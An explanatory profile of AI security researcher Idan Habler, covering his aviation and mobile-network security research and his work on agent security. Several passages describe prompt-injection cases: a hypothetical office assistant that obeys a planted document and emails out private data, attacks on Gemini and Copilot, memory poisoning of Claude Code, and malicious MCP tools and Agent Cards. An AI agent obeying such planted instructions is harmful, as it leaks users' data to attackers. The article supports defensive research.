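# Idan Habler: a career from academic security research to AI security at Intuit and Cisco

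## Who Idan Habler is and where he has worked

Idan Habler is an Israeli computer scientist who studies AI security at Cisco, the American networking company. He works mainly on AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running commands or calling other software. According to his Cisco biography, his subjects include the threats these agents face and how they can safely use tools and interact with one another. He holds a doctorate from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and worked at Intuit, the financial software company, before joining Cisco. He also helps write guidance for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer body that publishes advice on software security.

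Habler and his colleagues at Cisco recently found a way to plant instructions in the notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps between sessions. The instructions continued to shape the agent's behaviour after the original task was over. Anthropic changed the product after Cisco reported the flaw, as Habler wrote in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. In a 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, he argued that companies should govern an agent's memory as strictly as they govern passwords and identities. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues have since tested attacks through memory files on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with four models, and published the results in *Bad Memory* in July 2026.

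In an earlier paper, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced that year so that AI agents could exchange tasks. The paper owes some of its readership to its timing. When *AgentMaster* (2025) presented a design for a system of cooperating agents three months later, this paper was the only work it cited on the use of A2A by itself, which reflects how early the paper came more than how good it is.

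### Agents, prompt injection and threat modeling

An AI agent acts on its conclusions, so an error that would make a chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent send a file to a stranger or run a harmful command. One common way to cause such errors is prompt injection, which means planting text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Attack What Matters*, a paper from the software company ServiceNow, attributes the weakness to models' inability to reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. A model receives its user's request and the documents it has fetched as one run of text, and nothing in that text dependably marks which sentences are instructions.

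Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to find the company's travel policy. The assistant searches the shared files and opens several, including a document that an outsider has shared with someone in the company. That document contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to collect private emails and send their contents to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction and also gives the worker a normal answer about travel.

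Security firms have shown that attacks of this kind work on commercial products. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. Noma Security used a single shared Google Doc to make Google's Gemini search leak months of private emails and documents, without the victim clicking on anything. Zenity Labs used one crafted document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently answer questions with false facts chosen by the attacker. The paper lists both as real-world incidents, but both were demonstrations by the security firms, so they don't show how often criminals use the attack.

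Threat modeling means listing, before an attack happens, who might attack a system, what they could do, and which defences answer each threat. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022), a study of mobile networks, sets out the steps in order. It follows a scheme that Bitton and others had based on one from NIST, the American standards institute. The analyst first identifies the assets, or whatever is worth protecting, and then the possible adversaries, with their goals and capabilities. The paper divides capabilities into what an attacker can reach and what an attacker knows. The analyst then lists the threats and, under each one, the concrete attacks that could bring it about. It makes sense to choose countermeasures only after these steps.

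For the office assistant, the assets are the mailbox and the shared files. The adversary is anyone who can share a document with an employee, and their goal is to get the emails out. They need no password and hardly any knowledge of the model. One defence would be to bar the assistant from sending anything outside the company while it is handling outside documents, and another would be to make it ask the employee first. This kind of analysis is useful for ranking dangers and finding missing defences, but it takes an experiment to find out whether an attack succeeds or a defence holds. Habler has published both analyses and experiments, and the difference matters when judging any one of his papers.

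Habler also helps develop OWASP's security guidance for developers. He co-leads the entry on memory poisoning in its list of ten leading risks for agents, and Cisco names him as a founding member of AIVSS, an OWASP project for scoring vulnerabilities in AI systems.

### Ben-Gurion University and two spellings of one name

Habler has a doctorate in software and information systems engineering. Cisco describes its subject as cyber risk assessment and advanced threats to complex systems, but gives no year. According to *Idan Habler, PhD*, a copy of a professional profile on the recruitment site Stackforce, he studied at Ben-Gurion for all three of his degrees: a bachelor's from 2013 to 2017, a master's from 2016 to 2018 and the doctorate from October 2019 to April 2024.

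That profile deserves some caution. Its heading gives Habler's title as chief executive, which is not among the jobs listed beneath it, and part of its description is the site's AI-generated guess at what he does. His publications do support the outline. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (Habler and Shabtai, November 2017) carries the address of the university's department of software and information systems engineering, and the mobile-network paper of January 2022 also places him at the university. Neither paper shows when he finished a degree.

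Both papers spell his name "Edan Habler", so a reader who searches only for "Idan" may miss them. The difference is probably because Hebrew names have no single spelling in Latin letters. An American patent application shows that this is one person. *Using Lstm Encoder-decoder Algorithm For Detecting Anomalous Ads-b Messages* (Shabtai and Habler, 2019) has the same title as the 2017 paper on detecting false position reports from aircraft. It lists the inventors as Asaf Shabtai and Idan Habler, and the applicant is a technology company at Ben-Gurion University.

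The overlap goes well beyond the title. Whole sentences from the paper's abstract recur in the application, including one that still begins "In this paper we propose". Both documents describe tests on data from six flight routes in which the method caught every attack, and both report the same rate of false alarms, 4.3% in the paper and 4.303% in the application. The application also refers back to an earlier filing of 3 August 2017, three months before the paper came out. Two different researchers called Habler, both working with Shabtai on the same experiment in the same months, is not a serious possibility. (What the patent office published in February 2019 was an application, and publication does not mean that the office granted a patent.)

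The link to the 2022 mobile-network paper is a little less direct, because no patent ties it to the name Idan. But the paper has the same unusual spelling, the same university and the same co-author, Shabtai. Its subject, assessing cyber risk in a complex system, also matches Cisco's description of the doctorate.

Cisco adds that Habler served in senior cyber research and development and cyber security roles in Israel's military.

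### Intuit and its adversarial AI team

At Intuit, Habler's title was Staff AI Security Researcher, "staff" being a senior technical grade. The firmest date for this job is 5 June 2025, when he was listed under that title on the programme of OWASP AppSec Israel, a software security conference. The A2A paper of April 2025 also gives Intuit as his affiliation. Stackforce dates the job from March 2024 to October 2025. Both dated documents fall within that period, but the copied Stackforce profile is the only source for the months he started and left.

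He belonged to Intuit's A2RS team. His OWASP AppSec Israel biography and the A2A paper expand the name as Adversarial AI Security reSearch, while Intuit's job advertisement *Staff AI Security Researcher* (2025) calls the team AI Adversarial Robustness Research. Under both names, the team is described as looking for weaknesses in AI applications and developing defences against them.

The advertisement describes this work most fully. Team members study how AI systems fail under attack. They do "red team" work, examining a system as an attacker would, and "blue team" work, strengthening it. They also maintain a collection of research literature and open-source tools, and share what they learn within the company and in public, including through papers and conference talks. Intuit asked for at least six years in cyber security research and knowledge of AI "well beyond prompt engineering". Intuit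 says it has about 100 million customers across products that include TurboTax for tax returns and QuickBooks for business accounts, so an assistant that leaked what it read could do considerable damage.

Intuit posted the advertisement for Habler's former job title on 22 October 2025, the same month that Stackforce lists for his departure. This is consistent with his having left, but Intuit did not say it was replacing anyone, and a growing team would have posted the same advertisement.

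Itsik Mantin heads AI security research at Intuit. BSidesTLV's *Itsik Mantin*, a speaker page from a Tel Aviv security conference, says that he maps and assesses threats to AI-powered applications, including agents, and builds defences, a remit very close to that of A2RS. He previously worked at NDS, F5, Imperva and Imvision, and his earlier security work covered subjects including cryptography, cars and fraud. In one of the talks listed in Sessionize's *Itsik Mantin*, he proposes that attacks on an AI application should help its developers. Testers would sort their attacks by the threat each one represents, developers would patch the application's instructions where an attack got through, and the application would run on a model chosen for its robustness.

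Ron Bitton, the second author of the 2022 mobile-network paper, also works at Intuit. The Org's *Ron Bitton* lists him as a Principal AI Security Researcher there, with a doctorate from Ben-Gurion on AI-based methods for assessing cyber risk. The threat-modeling scheme in the 2022 paper came from Bitton's earlier research, so he and Habler had already worked with the same method together by the time both were at Intuit. The Org does not list when Bitton joined or whether he belongs to A2RS, and any claim that one man brought the other to the company would be a guess.

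Much less is on record about Habler's own tasks at Intuit than about the team. His conference biography gives his title, his membership of A2RS and his expertise in threat modeling and risk assessment, but does not name a product he tested or a defence he built. The job advertisement lists the duties of a post, which may not have matched his own work. Both he and Mantin list the talk "Agent Autonomy Exploited", about the risks of connecting agents to outside tools and to each other, which suggests that they worked on it together.

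The A2A paper lists the team's name under Habler's, but he states in a footnote that the work is unrelated to his position at Intuit. His three co-authors, from DistributedApps.ai, Amazon Web Services and Google, attached the same disclaimer about their own employers. The paper is good evidence that Habler worked at Intuit in April 2025, but it doesn't show what his job there involved.

### Cisco

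Stackforce dates the move to Cisco to December 2025. The earliest dated document that supports this is the February 2026 paper by Habler and colleagues, which describes a tool for finding planted documents in the searchable stores that AI systems draw on and lists Cisco as his affiliation. Help Net Security introduced him as a Cisco researcher in April. These documents and the conference programme place the change of employer between 5 June 2025 and February 2026. The profile's dates fit that range and leave about a month between the two jobs, but no firmer source supports the exact months. Stackforce also puts "Senior Technical Lead" before his title, which Cisco gives only as "AI Security Researcher".

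Some speaker pages are out of date. BSidesTLV's *Idan Habler*, in a version generated on 16 March 2026, still lists him at Intuit. Its text matches his 2025 conference biography word for word, so most likely nobody updated it. The Cisco paper was already out by then, and an affiliation an author gives on his own paper is better evidence than a biography reused by organisers.

At Cisco, Habler works alongside Vineeth Sai Narajala, who co-wrote the A2A paper with him while at Amazon Web Services and is now in the same part of Cisco, AI Software and Platform, according to Cisco's *Vineeth Sai Narajala*. They and Amy Chang, another Cisco researcher, co-wrote the February 2026 paper with others. The three also wrote a post for Cisco's blog on the dangers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's computer.

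His publications are now more closely tied to his job than they were at Intuit. Cisco hosts the code for the tool in the February 2026 paper under the name of its AI security group, and Cisco reported the Claude Code flaw to Anthropic. Habler has also kept his connection to OWASP, and the February paper lists his affiliation as "Cisco — OWASP".

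## Research at Ben-Gurion University: false aircraft messages and scored threats

In 2017, Habler was working with Asaf Shabtai at Ben-Gurion University on a weakness in how aircraft report their position. Aircraft carry a system called ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast), which works out their position from navigation satellites and broadcasts it with the flight number, altitude and speed about four times a second. Nearby aircraft and ground stations receive the messages, and controllers use them to follow traffic. ADS-B is more accurate than radar and works over oceans and mountains, but its designers gave little thought to security.

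### Why ADS-B can be spoofed

ADS-B messages are unencrypted and unsigned, and a transmitter does not have to identify itself before sending. Someone on the ground with an off-the-shelf radio can therefore falsify a flight's position or invent a "ghost" aircraft, and a receiver can't tell these messages from those of a real aircraft.

Habler and Shabtai judged it impractical to secure the messages with cryptography. Stopping forgeries would require authentication, which is proof of who sent a message, because encryption alone only hides messages from eavesdroppers. Both depend on cryptographic keys, which somebody would have to manage for aircraft and ground stations all over the world. Most aircraft already carried ADS-B, the American regulator had made it compulsory by 2020, and changes to aircraft electronics have to pass strict regulation. Other researchers had proposed checking the radio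 signal itself, for example by comparing the times at which it reached several ground stations, but that requires extra receivers.

Habler and Shabtai chose anomaly detection, which learns what normal data look like and flags departures. It leaves ADS-B unchanged and runs as software on each aircraft, using messages the aircraft already receives. However, an anomaly detector can show only that a message is unusual, not that it is false, and a pilot flying around a storm also produces unusual messages.

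Detection would be useful even if cryptography were practical. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) point out in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* that an attacker with a stolen key could send false messages that pass every cryptographic check. A detector would still be needed to recognize that the flight described in those messages makes no sense.

### How the detector works

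Flights between the same two airports usually follow similar paths, so Habler and Shabtai trained a separate model for each route. They turned each message into a list of numbers: the aircraft's speed, latitude, longitude, altitude and heading, and its distances from a few reference points taken from the route's average path. The distances show how far along the route the aircraft is, which matters because an altitude of 5,000 feet is normal near an airport but strange halfway across a continent.

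The model is an LSTM (long short-term memory) encoder-decoder that processes windows of 15 consecutive messages. An LSTM is a type of neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information about earlier items. One LSTM, the encoder, compresses the window into a fixed-length list of numbers. Another, the decoder, produces an approximate copy of the 15 messages from that list. The researchers trained the pair only on legitimate flights, so it should reconstruct normal windows well and unfamiliar ones badly, which makes a bad reconstruction a warning sign.

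To measure how bad a reconstruction is, they compared each message with its rebuilt copy using cosine similarity. This treats the two lists of numbers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The score for a window adds up the shortfalls:

anomaly score = sum over the 15 messages of (1 − cosine similarity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model rebuilds all 15 messages in a window at a similarity of 0.99. Each message adds 0.01 to the window's score, for a total of 0.15. If one message is false and its similarity falls to 0.60, it adds 0.40 instead, and the total rises to 0.54.

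Habler and Shabtai scored windows from legitimate flights and set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of those windows stayed below. If the threshold were 0.30 in the example, the window with the false message would trigger an alarm. A subtler attack that lowered all 15 similarities to 0.985 would score 0.225 and would not trigger an alarm.

### What the 2017 test found

For their test, Habler and Shabtai used recordings of real flights on six routes, with 54 to 80 flights per route, from the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. They trained each model on nine tenths of a route's flights and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every flight. They falsified 70 consecutive messages in each test flight in four ways. The random noise attack multiplied the values by random numbers between 0 and 2. The route swap replaced the messages with part of a flight from Thailand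 to Uzbekistan. The two gradual drifts raised or lowered the altitude by 400 feet in the first false message, 800 in the second, and so on.

The detector caught the noise and the route swap at the first false message, and flagged 97 to 99% of the windows that contained false data. It did much worse on the drifts:

| Route | Flights | False windows flagged, altitude raised / lowered | Messages before first alarm, raised / lowered |
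|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv–London | 80 | 37% / 45% | 27 / 26 |
| Tel Aviv–Milan | 65 | 43% / 52% | 33 / 29 |
| Moscow–London | 54 | 59% / 65% | 33 / 29 |
| San Francisco–Washington | 70 | 56% / 63% | 36 / 31 |
| Kyiv–Paris | 68 | 52% / 61% | 37 / 32 |
| Mexico City–Las Vegas | 80 | 49% / 49% | 35 / 35 |

Habler and Shabtai attribute the delay to the fact that a drift changes only the altitude, while the cruder attacks change several values at once. The delay matters because the error grows with every message. The reported altitude is wrong by 10,400 feet after 26 messages and by 14,800 feet after 37. Errors that large are conspicuous, and an attacker could do harm with much smaller ones.

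The method detected all the attacks, as the abstract states, but a single flagged window was enough to count as a detection. Each attack touches 84 overlapping windows, so a detector that flagged 5% of windows at random, each independently of the others, would hit at least one of them about 99% of the time. Habler and Shabtai also tried a stricter rule, under which the system raises an alarm only after 5, 10 or 15 suspicious windows in a row. It still caught every attack, even at 15, which is better evidence because chance could not explain it.

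The false-alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives an average of 4.3%, but this does not clearly follow from the paper's tables. Averaged over all routes and attacks, the rate for single windows is about 5.1%, as expected from a threshold that 5% of normal windows exceed by design. Under the stricter rule, the averages are about 3.8% for 5 windows in a row, 1.2% for 10 and 0.5% for 15. The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing, because on the Milan route the rate rises from about 5.6% for single windows to 8.7% for five in a row, and a stricter rule should never produce more alarms. This does not undermine the method, but 4.3% is best read as "around one in twenty", which is far too many false alarms for a cockpit. The rule of 15 in a row therefore looks more usable, although it gives a later warning.

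### From one aircraft to the whole sky

The 2017 paper did not compare the method with any others. Habler and Shabtai added a comparison with five common anomaly-detection algorithms in a longer journal version in 2018, which used thirteen sets of flights. Their method again caught every attack, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.5%, and outperformed all five algorithms in every case.

The design was limited because each model analysed one aircraft at a time, without data on the others around it. In a follow-up, *VizADS-B*, Akerman, Habler and Shabtai (2019) drew all the aircraft within an area of 10,000 square kilometres as a series of images and trained a model to rebuild the series. This removed the need for a separate model for each route. They also highlighted the part of an image that caused an alarm, so that a pilot could judge whether to believe the alarm. They tested five attacks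 around five airports and detected most of them, whereas all the attacks in the earlier study were detected.

*Analyzing Sequences of Airspace States to Detect Anomalous Traffic Conditions* (2022) returned to LSTMs but still covered the wider airspace, with a model that learns how aircraft move through a monitored region. The model detected all the attacks injected into six datasets. It also flagged a real flight that had left its planned route, which was a useful check because the anomaly was not artificial. This result also shows the limit of the approach, since the detector flags unusual movement whether the messages are false or the aircraft really has gone somewhere unexpected.

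Ngamboé and colleagues call Habler and Shabtai pioneers in applying machine learning to detecting false aircraft messages. They criticise the method for ignoring surrounding traffic, a limitation Akerman and colleagues had already recognised, and say that LSTM-based models like it struggle with gradual attacks. For a drift in speed, they cite an F1 score of 0.886 for an LSTM autoencoder like Habler and Shabtai's, against 0.989 for their own newer model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. Their altitude drift was also much gentler, at 82 feet per message instead of 400.

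That comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage. The figure of 0.886 comes from another group's experiment on different data. The newer model also trained on labelled examples of the attacks it had to recognise, while Habler and Shabtai's learns only from normal flights. When Ngamboé and colleagues tested their model on an attack it had not seen, in which an aircraft appears to stand still in the air, its score fell to 0.910. Still, the weakness on drifts is real and was already visible in the 2017 results.

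### Classifying attacks on aircraft

*Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) surveys the aircraft systems other than ADS-B, from landing aids and satellite links to pilots' tablets and passengers' screens. A version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024 as *Assessing Aircraft Security*.

The survey sorts attackers into six tiers, from "lone wolves" using techniques found on the internet to national intelligence agencies. It lists 26 capabilities that an attack might require, such as transmitting on a certain radio band, being near a runway or controlling a satellite, and estimates how easily each tier could obtain them. It then matches known attacks with the capabilities they need. Injecting a ghost aircraft through ADS-B requires only a transmitter for the right band and a position on the ground or on board. Finally, the survey labels the attacks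 using STRIDE, a standard scheme whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

Habler, Bitton and Shabtai also adapted MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how attackers behave, for aviation. ATT&CK covered office networks, mobile phones and industrial control systems, but not aircraft. It separates tactics, the attacker's aim at each stage, from techniques, the means of achieving it. Eight of the aviation version's nine tactics come from ATT&CK, including reconnaissance, gaining initial access and avoiding detection, and the researchers filled them with techniques specific to aircraft. They added the ninth, "Impair Supporting Communication", because an aircraft depends on constantly exchanging information with controllers, satellites, airlines and service companies, and cutting those links can be an aim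 in itself.

The ghost aircraft is one of their worked cases. The attacker first listens to real ADS-B traffic to learn where aircraft are, then transmits false messages that fit the existing flight paths, and keeps transmitting so that the ghost stays on the screen. Some categories fit awkwardly, such as "persistence", which in a computer network means keeping access after a restart but here just means continuing to broadcast. Still, the exercise makes it possible to compare a radio attack with, say, a break-in through a maintenance laptop, and to see at which stage a defence could interrupt either one.

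The survey catalogs reported attacks but acknowledges that researchers presented several of them at conferences without sufficient evidence. It also notes that aviation experts dispute one researcher's claim to have reached flight systems from a passenger seat.

### Scoring threats to a mobile network

Habler and other Ben-Gurion researchers worked with Deutsche Telekom's T-Labs to study attacks on machine-learning models in the Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN), a design for the part of a mobile network that connects phones to antennas. O-RAN's open interfaces let operators combine equipment from different makers, and it relies on machine learning to manage traffic. The attacks, known as adversarial machine learning, exploit how a model learns or predicts. An attacker can craft an input that the model misjudges (evasion) or corrupt the data it learns from (poisoning).

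*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis in Open Radio Access Networks*, the original version of the study by Bitton, Avraham and colleagues (2022), does not list Habler as an author. A version that lists him first cites work from 2023, so he joined during a later revision. Habler and colleagues later published the study as a peer-reviewed article. The revised title adds the word "remediation", and he may have worked mainly on the defences, but the author lists do not show who wrote what.

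The study's main example is traffic steering, in which the network predicts how good a phone's connection will be and decides which antenna cell should serve it. In an evasion attack on the model that rates a phone's signal, the team repeatedly adjusted the signal data and checked the model's decisions until the model rated an excellent signal as poor. Many such signals could make the network move phones between cells unnecessarily. The team illustrated the attack with a single case, which they ran offline on simulated data because the O-RAN software available to them did not yet include the whole steering process.

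To rank this attack against others, they devised a formula:

risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood

Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the type of attack has worked in earlier research. Impact is the analyst's judgement of the damage, from 2 for "very low" to 10 for "very high". Likelihood is the average of the attacker's scores, each from 0 to 1, on the capabilities the attack requires. If an attack requires three capabilities and the attacker scores 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 on them, the likelihood is 0.8. With an effectiveness of 0.5 and a medium impact of 6, the risk is 0.5 × 6 × 0.8 = 2.4.

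Among the threats to traffic steering from a malicious phone, the top-ranked was poisoning by an attacker who knows the model's inner workings, which scored 1 × 10 × 0.790 = 7.90. The evasion technique that the team had demonstrated scored only 3.64, mainly because they gave it an effectiveness of 0.5. The paper explains that poisoning could work because the network retrains its models on data from phones, but it reports no experiment in which poisoning succeeded.

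The score of 7.90 also depends on a generous assumption about the attacker's access. In the study's general list of attackers, an attacker using a phone knows only what task the model performs and sees only its decisions. In the traffic-steering example, however, the team assumed that the attacker could obtain the model itself, because O-RAN software is open. An operator that kept its trained models private could reasonably lower the score.

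A more basic problem is that the formula averages the capability scores. If an attack requires three capabilities and the attacker fully has two but lacks the third, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, so the likelihood is 0.67. With full effectiveness and the highest impact, the risk is 6.7, although the attack is impossible. Multiplying the three scores, or taking the lowest, would give a likelihood of zero.

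The team's own spreadsheet seems to avoid this error. It gives six of the sixteen attack techniques a risk of 0.00, including one that needs the model's confidence scores, which a phone never receives. The zeros are sensible, but the published formula does not produce them, and the paper does not state the cut-off rule that would. Anyone applying the formula by hand could therefore rank an impossible attack above a feasible one.

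Scores of this kind are not measurements, so a likelihood of 0.790 does not mean that an attack has a 79% chance of happening. Habler returned to such scores in OWASP's AIVSS project. The study recommends defences against the top threat, such as cleaning the training data or adding a second model to spot poisoned samples, but the team did not test whether any would protect traffic steering.

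## Intuit and OWASP: how agents can trust tools and each other

AI agents depend on tools and other agents that strangers have built. At Intuit, Habler turned to this problem, which grows with every new agent. Two protocols, or shared rules for exchanging data, are central to it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and sends the agent a description of each one, including its name, purpose and expected inputs. The language model uses these descriptions to choose a tool. A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent pass a task to another.

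Habler and colleagues use an insurance claim to show how MCP and A2A work together. A claims agent uses MCP to look up the customer's policy in a database. It then uses A2A to ask a car-rental agent for a replacement vehicle, and the rental agent uses its own MCP connection to see which cars are available. The claims agent has to trust that the rental agent really belongs to the rental company, and both agents have to trust their tools.

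Between April and June 2025, Habler co-wrote at least five papers on this kind of trust. Narajala, then still at Amazon Web Services, worked on all five, and Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai worked on three. Habler was first author of only one, the A2A paper, whose four authors state that they contributed equally. Cisco credits Narajala with helping on some of Habler's later research at the company.

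*Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Narajala and Habler, 2025), the earliest of the five, is a general guide for companies. It recommends isolating MCP servers from the rest of the network, granting access only for as long as a task needs it, and watching tools for unusual behaviour. Most of this advice adapts established security practice, and the guide reports no experiments. It also recommends signing tool descriptions so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, which became the core of a separate proposal two months later.

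### Threats to agents that share tasks

For the A2A paper, Habler and his co-authors used MAESTRO, a threat-modeling scheme for AI agents that Huang had published in February 2025. It divides a system into seven layers:

1. the AI models
2. the data they use
3. the software frameworks and protocols that agents run on
4. the servers and networks underneath
5. monitoring
6. security controls and legal compliance
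7. the wider ecosystem in which agents meet

The analyst asks what could go wrong in each layer, then looks for attacks that start in one layer and cause damage in another. In one of the paper's two case studies, agents from several companies edit documents together. A forged description of an agent (layer 3) could let an attacker take over a task and its data (layer 2), and poor records (layer 5) could hide the theft. The paper rates both the likelihood and the impact as "high" but shows no calculation, whereas the mobile-network study used a risk formula.

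The analysis identified ten threats. Two concern the Agent Card, a public file that describes an agent's skills, its address and how to log in to it. An attacker can forge a card and publish it at a web address that resembles the real one, so that other agents send their tasks to the wrong address. An attacker can also write a prompt injection into a card, which another agent's model reads when choosing which agent to work with.

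Habler and colleagues recommend digital signatures, secure connections and a trusted registry of cards to guard against forgery. Signatures don't help against a poisoned card if the attacker is also its publisher. They suggest countering that threat by cleaning the text before it reaches a model, allowing only certain characters and checking that each field has the right format. These measures work better against malicious code than against malicious instructions, because an instruction in plain English uses ordinary letters and can fit the format.

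Other threats concern the tasks themselves. Suppose one agent asks another to pay a supplier. An attacker who records the request could send it again and cause a second payment. The paper's remedies are to include a single-use number in every request, reject old requests, and design tasks so that repeating them has no further effect. Attackers could also alter the results that agents send back, but signatures on those results would reveal the changes. The team published examples of secure code but did not test the attacks or measure how well the defences work.

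In a later and much stricter study of A2A, *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) converted version 1.0 of the specification into a map of the 37 possible states of an exchange between agents and the 76 permitted steps between them. They used AI models to search the map for ways an agent could do harm while obeying every rule, assuming that all the optional protections, including signed Agent Cards, were switched on. Of 15 distinct weaknesses that passed the automated checks, the researchers confirmed 11 by hand and rejected four. When they gave a model the specification without the map, it proposed nine attacks, none of which survived checking.

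Both lists include tampering with results and agents gaining more access than they should have. But most of the threats in Habler's paper involve an outsider who forges, steals or intercepts something, or software that skips a check, and careful developers can prevent many of them, whereas the 11 weaknesses lie in the protocol's own rules. Two of the most serious are missing from Habler's paper. A2A does not record who owns a conversation, and when a task passes through several agents, the later ones cannot determine whom they are acting for. Lotfi and colleagues reported both to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes.

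The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier paper, which came out the same month Google announced A2A and aimed to advise developers, not to analyse every rule. The later findings are also limited, since the researchers checked three of them with formal mathematical models but did not try them on working agents.

### ETDI: signing a tool and noticing when it changes

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) applied signatures to MCP tools. Manish Bhatt and Narajala were joint lead authors, and Habler was third author. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposed extension to MCP meant to counter two attacks. In tool squatting, a malicious tool poses as a trusted one by copying its name and description. In a rug pull, a tool is harmless until the user has approved it and then changes.

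The paper uses "tool squatting" in its title and "tool poisoning" in its text for the same attack. In their guide for companies, however, Narajala and Habler had used "tool poisoning" to mean hiding harmful instructions in a tool's description. ETDI's signatures are effective against impostors, but they don't stop a publisher from signing a description that contains harmful instructions.

One of the paper's examples is a tool that changes the wallpaper on a user's computer every day. Under ETDI, it would go through these steps:

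1. The publisher writes a definition with the tool's name, description, inputs, version number and permissions, in this case to use the internet and change the wallpaper. The publisher signs the definition with a secret key.
2. The user's software checks the signature with the publisher's public key. An impostor can copy the definition, but cannot sign it as the publisher without stealing the secret key.
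3. The user sees the permissions and approves the tool. The software saves the version number and a hash, a short fingerprint of the definition that changes if anyone edits the text.
4. Later, the publisher adds permission to read files. This requires a new version and a new signature, and the software asks the user to approve the tool again. If the publisher keeps the old version number, the changed fingerprint gives the edit away.

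The paper's sample procedure has a gap. If the software receives an older version than the one the user approved, it logs a warning and leaves the decision to a policy the sample does not include. It then saves the older version as approved without asking the user. An attacker who controlled the server could use this to bring back a version with a known flaw. The sample is deliberately simplified, and a developer could easily close the gap.

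A more serious objection is that a valid signature shows who published a tool, not that the tool is safe. The code usually runs on the publisher's server, where the user cannot see it, and the publisher can change it without touching the signed definition. In the wallpaper example as the paper first describes it, the tool's name and version stay the same while new code on the server searches the user's documents for financial information. To address this, the paper includes a fingerprint of the tool's interface (the requests it accepts and the answers it returns). But a tool can start copying files without changing its interface. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, list this as an open problem for signatures in general.

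ETDI's second layer would help more in this case. Before a tool acts, a separate program would check which tool made the request, what action it requested, on which file and under what circumstances. The program could block a wallpaper tool from opening the documents folder. It could also control which tools may call each other, so that a tool with few permissions cannot use those of a more powerful one. This depends on every request passing through the check, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would have to certify that every request does.

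A real case shows how hard rug pulls are to stop. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over 15 versions, then began secretly copying its users' emails to an outside server. ETDI could have shown users that Postmark was not the publisher. But a tool that can already send email needs no new permission to add a hidden recipient, so the change might not have triggered a new request for approval. A rule limiting who could receive the emails would have been more likely to stop the copying.

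The ETDI team adapted MCP's Python development kit to show that the idea is feasible, but did not report how many attacks it stopped or how much it slowed tools down. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 defences for MCP against a list of 23 kinds of attack, on paper and without running any attacks. They credited ETDI with covering 22% of the list, while the best defence reached 34%. Company-wide security frameworks, with Narajala and Habler's guide as the example, got 30%, more than ETDI, even though a guide enforces nothing by itself.

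### ANS: a directory for agents

ETDI checks a tool after an agent has found it. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier step of finding another agent and checking its identity. Huang led the paper, Habler was third author, and Akram Sheriff of Cisco, where Habler did not yet work, was fourth. They modelled ANS on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning website names into numerical addresses.

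An ANS name contains more than a website's name does. It includes the protocol the agent uses, the agent's own name, what it can do, who provides it and which version it is. An agent that needs a document translated could therefore search for a translation agent from a provider it trusts.

To join the directory, an agent sends its details to a registration authority, which checks them and the organisation behind the agent. A certificate authority then issues a digital certificate that ties the agent's name to its public key, and the directory stores both. When another agent looks up that name, the service picks the newest version that meets the request. It checks the signature on the stored record and confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted authority and has not been revoked. If these checks pass, it returns the address, and the two agents then talk directly. The suggested limit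 for keeping an address before checking again is five minutes, so agents could keep trusting another agent for a few minutes after the authority revokes its certificate.

As with tools, a certificate does not show that an agent is honest, or even competent. Huang and colleagues partly address this by proposing tests. For example, an agent that claims to recognise the mood of a text would receive a text whose mood the tester already knows. This checks ability, but an agent could pass and still misuse the data it receives later. A2A has no such test, and Lotfi and colleagues include the unverified skills on Agent Cards among the 11 weaknesses they identify.

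Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Binding Agent ID*. They acknowledge that ANS makes agents easy to find, but argue that it doesn't tie an agent's actions to a person who is liable for them, or guarantee which code the agent is running. The claim about liability is slightly too strong, because ANS requires a check on the agent's owner. But knowing who owns an agent doesn't prove that the owner authorised a particular purchase. Lin and colleagues built a prototype that combines a biometric check of the owner with a cryptographic proof of the code.

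The ANS paper links to some code but lists building and evaluating a working prototype as future work. It also leaves open how fast lookups would be and who would settle disputes over names.

### Adoption and the lesson of the early web

ANS has been used more in practice than ETDI. OWASP included ANS in its generative AI security project, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, launched an agent registry based on it in late 2025. Acharya and Gupta used ETDI's ideas in their own larger design, which they have not built. In April 2026 they were still urging MCP's stewards to require signed tool definitions, the central idea of ETDI.

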